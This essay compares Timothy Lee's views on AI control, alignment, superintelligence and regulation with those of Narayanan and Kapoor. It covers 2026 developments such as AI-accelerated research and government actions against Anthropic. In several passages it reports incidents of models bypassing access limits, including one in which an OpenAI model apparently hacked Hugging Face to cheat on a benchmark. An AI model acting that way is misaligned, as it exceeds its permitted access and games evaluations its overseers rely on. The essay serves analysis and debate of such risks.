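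Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods of control very similar to Lee's. Like him, they recommend least privilege. They reject human approval of every action for the reason Lee discovered, which is that the human starts approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions, and simpler AI systems that supervise more capable ones.

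Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer than Lee to the argument from competition. American meatpackers, steamboat operators and airlines all once competed by neglecting safety, and regulators stopped them by making companies pay for the harm they caused. Among self-driving companies, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its license. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this kind of regulation has not worked for social media, where it is hard to prove what caused a particular harm. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so they have no answer to the reader who brought up Ukraine.

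### Mythos and the limits of control

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws, bypassed limits on its access. According to the notes for an April 2026 episode of *AI Summer*, Kapoor said the incident showed weak control rather than a failure of alignment.

Anthropic saw an alignment problem as well. A change log in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of Mythos, refers to "alignment failure modes" that the company had identified in the model. The two descriptions are compatible. A bank robbed by its own clerk has both hired the wrong person and left the vault open. Kapoor's point is that the bank can fix the vault without knowing what its clerks are thinking, which is sensible advice about what to do next.

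The Mythos case gives less support to the claim that control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Anthropic knows its models better than any customer will, and the limits it set still failed. Mythos was also strong in the skill that Lee's reader had worried about, since a model that can find flaws in an operating system may also be able to find them in whatever is supposed to contain it. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) urged policymakers to consider the risk of losing control of the model as well as the risk of hackers misusing it.

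Agents exceeded their limits in other incidents during 2026. METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI, investigated the agents' behavior in one of them, a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Lee had allowed for such failures, writing in 2025 that some organizations would supervise their agents badly and have to learn by trial and error. Trial and error is tolerable as long as each error is small enough to recover from, and how long that stays true depends partly on how fast the systems improve.

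### AI research in 2026

AI research is a difficult case for Lee, Narayanan and Kapoor. Labs can run many of their experiments on computers, so they face few of the delays that protect hospitals and factories from rapid change.

The labs' reports from late 2026 are mixed on how much AI speeds up their research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

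The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, computing power and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. They saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

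The figure of two is very uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers. Even so, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the result puts the world several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. He says a naive extrapolation would bring full recursive self-improvement in less than a year.

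In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control.

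Lee discussed some of this year's developments with the writer Robert Wright before METR's assessment came out. They talked in February about where Lee looks for signs of a singularity, in *Is the Singularity Near?* (Wright and Lee, 2026). They returned to the subject in May in *Is the AI Takeoff Starting?* (Wright and Lee, 2026), which covered Mythos and whether AI is a normal technology.

Lee's 2024 forecast has held up well in one respect. AI now writes most of the code at leading labs, but people still direct the work, and there was no identifiable moment when machines took over. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the same gradual change. But Lee also predicted that each generation of AI would make the next "a little bit easier" to create, and a doubling of the pace of development would exceed that prediction.

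Faster research does not weaken his argument about experiments in biology or war, because an AI that arrives two years early would still have to test any organisms it designed. The argument about the second-best AI is more vulnerable because it depends on rivals never being far behind. If research moves twice as fast, a three-month lead amounts to what used to be six months of progress. If Anthropic is speeding up and Google DeepMind is not, the gap between them will grow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

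## Where Lee departs from Narayanan and Kapoor

Lee stated his views on superintelligence and alignment plainly in response to Yudkowsky and Soares, but he is not known to have published any criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor. Differences between his views and theirs must therefore be inferred by comparing their writing, and some of these inferences are much safer than others.

### Superintelligence

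In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Understanding AI, Lee mostly criticizes the book, but he also calls the "normie skeptics" outside the industry "too complacent" for thinking superintelligent AI is too distant to worry about. He doesn't know when AI will surpass human intelligence, but he expects enough progress over the next decade that people should "start taking these questions seriously".

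Whether that criticism applies to Narayanan and Kapoor depends on what they believe, which their readers dispute. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe superintelligent AI as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". The AI Futures Project takes this to mean that it is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". But according to a newsletter account of a May 2025 debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, they don't necessarily reject superintelligent models, only a fast takeoff that would bring them within a few years.

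The essay gives some support to both readings. Narayanan and Kapoor object to ranking species and machines on a single scale of intelligence, which they think nobody can define or measure. They also expect AI to far outdo people at "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks". But they write "We do not know" about what follows the advanced AI they describe. So they consider the concept confused, expect nothing like it in the period they discuss, and take no position on what comes later.

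The AI Futures Project answers the complaint about definitions with a parody paper from 2017, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is longer than a person but narrower, yet a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. This is a good reply on definitions, but it doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's separate argument that power matters more than intelligence.

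Lee skips the conceptual objection. He treats superhuman AI as something that may well exist and argues about what it could do. This seems to conflict with his remark a few months earlier that he didn't really believe in superintelligence. He may have changed his mind over the summer of 2025, but it seems more likely that he was using the word in two senses. In his review, he allows for machines smarter than any person but calls the idea that they would have "God-like capabilities" far-fetched.

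Lee agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that some events are unpredictable, but he doesn't claim, as they do, that people are already close to the limit in forecasting and persuasion. The AI Futures Project compares that claim to seeing the fastest human run 25 miles per hour and concluding that nothing can go faster. This objection damages Narayanan and Kapoor's argument much more than Lee's, which depends only on the claim that a superintelligence would still have to run experiments.

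Lee departs most clearly from Narayanan and Kapoor on when to start thinking about AI's more distant future. They do not find it "necessary or useful to envision a world further ahead" than their essay does. They give no dates, though the AI Futures Project guesses from their comparison with industrialization and electricity that they have 50 to 100 years in mind. Lee wants people to think seriously now about what comes after that. He has done so himself, and his view of how dangerous it would be is still close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

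### Alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot train an AI to follow instructions predictably or to put human values first. "I think this argument is correct," Lee writes in Understanding AI. When Narayanan and Kapoor call alignment "extremely brittle" and say the problem is probably unfixable, they are discussing misuse, in which a person uses an obedient model to do harm.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords. A scammer and a company's IT department might both ask a chatbot for an email telling staff to update their accounts. The chatbot can't tell them apart unless it knows a great deal about who is asking, and giving it that much personal data would create a new security risk. Even a model with perfect values would face this obstacle, because it would lack the necessary context. The obstacle Lee accepts is that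 training itself may produce a model with the wrong goals, however much the model knows about its users.

Lee concedes that researchers don't know how to give a model exactly the goals they want. If they solved that problem, scammers could still use a model to write their emails. Lee therefore differs in substance from Narayanan and Kapoor, even though all three rely on safeguards outside the model in practice. Against phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor, as quoted by the AI Futures Project, want to rely mainly on email filters, browser protections and secure operating systems.

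They also differ on how seriously to take the possibility that an AI will have dangerous goals of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" risk they discuss. They mean that the risk may be zero and that research could settle the question, much as further measurements did for the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. Lee can't easily say the same, because he accepts a central premise of the argument for that risk. If he is wrong about how little power intelligence brings, he has no other argument against the risk, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor can still doubt that the dangerous goals would arise.

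The AI Futures Project presses this point with a comparison to espionage. Good passwords will stop an ordinary criminal but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. An agency facing such an opponent also has to make sure its own employees aren't enemy spies. The comparison challenges anyone who relies on control without alignment, and it is harder for Lee to answer because he has already agreed that nobody knows how to vet AI systems.

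Lee's concession may matter less than this suggests, because it is only one sentence long and he uses it mainly to set up his argument about biology.

### Regulation as a brake on adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the safety limits on consequential uses of AI are "often enforced through regulation". Lee once expected regulators to be just as important, but he changed his mind after the outcome of his bet with Avent. In his 2025 review he says the usual bottleneck is "the time and resources required to gain real-world experience" and doesn't mention regulation. This suggests that he now gives regulation less weight than they do, though the review is about takeover, not adoption, and he has elsewhere cited the slow bureaucracy of banks and hospitals as a safeguard.

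This difference in emphasis matters because governments can waive rules. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI companies avoid many of the usual obstacles. The AI Futures Project also expects superintelligent systems to help labs persuade officials to cut red tape. Waiving rules would not make a car able to drive itself on ice or make cells grow faster in a laboratory.

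Even Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about experiments depends partly on what societies will permit. They write that societies "probably will not (and should not) allow" AI developers to rapidly scale up experiments on people and organizations. Lee stresses that experiments themselves are slow, which is harder for a government in a hurry to get around. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the difficulty of testing, but they rest more of their case on rules that politicians could change.

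### Policy and the disputes over Anthropic

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson by defending resilience. Thompson accepted their account of jobs but thought AI's risks were unusual enough to justify keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow diffusion doesn't protect against these risks, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company before doing harm.

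They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal governance. They object mainly that restricting access won't work for long. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly, but governments could at least partly enforce it because bombs require enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. A government determined to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to require licenses for new models and restrict open ones, then consider doing the same for the next technology.

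Kapoor and Narayanan would rather help schools, hospitals and power grid operators find their own security flaws, and improve the screening of synthetic biology orders. They admit that this requires many agencies to cooperate, which the American government is bad at. They don't oppose every restriction. They consider export controls on chips "modest", and they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they list the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk among their "concerning examples" of state control.

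Lee covered that dispute as a reporter. The Defense Department made the designation in February 2026, effectively barring the military and some of its contractors from using Anthropic's models. After reading the contract language OpenAI released about its own agreement with the Pentagon, Lee wrote that OpenAI appeared to have "undercut Anthropic". He thought the terms did little to stop the government from spying on Americans or building fully autonomous weapons. His opinion of the contract is firm, but it doesn't show whether he thinks governments should restrict AI models.

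A second dispute, in June 2026, came closer to that question. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals. Lee explained in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* that the company had no way to serve only Americans, so the order amounted to a ban. Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. The order was fairly extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria because it was precautionary, applied to the developer and came from the executive branch alone, although it used existing export-control powers.

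Lee himself concluded that the administration "likely has the power to seriously harm Anthropic". Alan Rozenshtein, a legal scholar and a guest on Lee's podcast, gave the opinion that the order was legally "plausible" on its face.

Two weeks later, Lee reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. The White House rejects that description. When the administration lifted its restrictions on the model in July, an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted", citing an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory licensing. Lee's "de facto" is still defensible, because a company that has just seen a rival lose its two best models has good reason to wait for approval even if no law requires it.

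Kapoor and Narayanan had warned about licensing when it was still a rumor, so Lee was reporting something very like what they feared. The free part of his post doesn't reveal whether he considers it a mistake. The subtitle of Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face to help it cheat on a benchmark*, published that July, hints at his priorities. It urges organizations across the internet to "move quickly to patch vulnerabilities", which is a resilience measure, though it doesn't use the term. His earlier suggestion that biological threats might justify tighter regulation of laboratories also fits their approach, since it targets the places where someone would make a weapon. On the available evidence, Lee leans toward their policy and doesn't visibly depart from it.

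### Cotra's "no takeoff at all"

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests that many people who aren't especially worried about extinction hold the unusual view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive very soon but take a very long time to transform the world. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

Cotra separates the camps by asking what would happen if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields make each year? On the fast-takeoff view, AI first improves itself for some months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months or even days. On what she calls the slow view, AI also has to automate factories and chipmaking, and the world becomes unrecognizable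 within years. She thinks most skeptics expect what she calls "no takeoff at all", in which research goes modestly faster or merely avoids slowing down.

The part about slow change in the world describes Lee well. He thinks experiments limit progress more than brainpower does, so automating brainpower would speed it up only somewhat. The part about AGI arriving very soon doesn't fit him, because he says he doesn't know when AI will surpass people. Cotra's example of an extremely short timeline, "negative two months", links to a post by Dean Ball, Lee's longtime podcast co-host, but Ball's forecasts are not Lee's. Cotra also warns that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder version in mind, which makes the wait for real change look longer than it is.

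Lee agrees with Cotra that the disagreement depends on whether a six-month lead in AI would bring a lead of centuries in weapons technology. In his Understanding AI review, he writes that if a superintelligence could "crack the secrets of DNA" in a week, he might find it plausible that it could get far enough ahead to outsmart all of humanity. Lee has therefore named a discovery that might change his mind, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor say that any need to revise their framework lies beyond the horizon they can usefully discuss. By Lee's standard, faster software research at Anthropic need not count much against his view, but a similar acceleration in drug development or materials science should.

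The events of summer 2026 are more relevant to his belief that AI is easy to control. In his July post on the Hugging Face incident, Lee reported that nobody had asked OpenAI's models to hack the site, "at least not explicitly". He doesn't say in the post's free opening whether this changed his view. His other posts in the Understanding AI archive from June to early August cover subjects such as image understanding and the export ban, and none of their titles suggests a change of mind. No later retraction is known, though that is weak evidence that he still holds everything he wrote in 2025.
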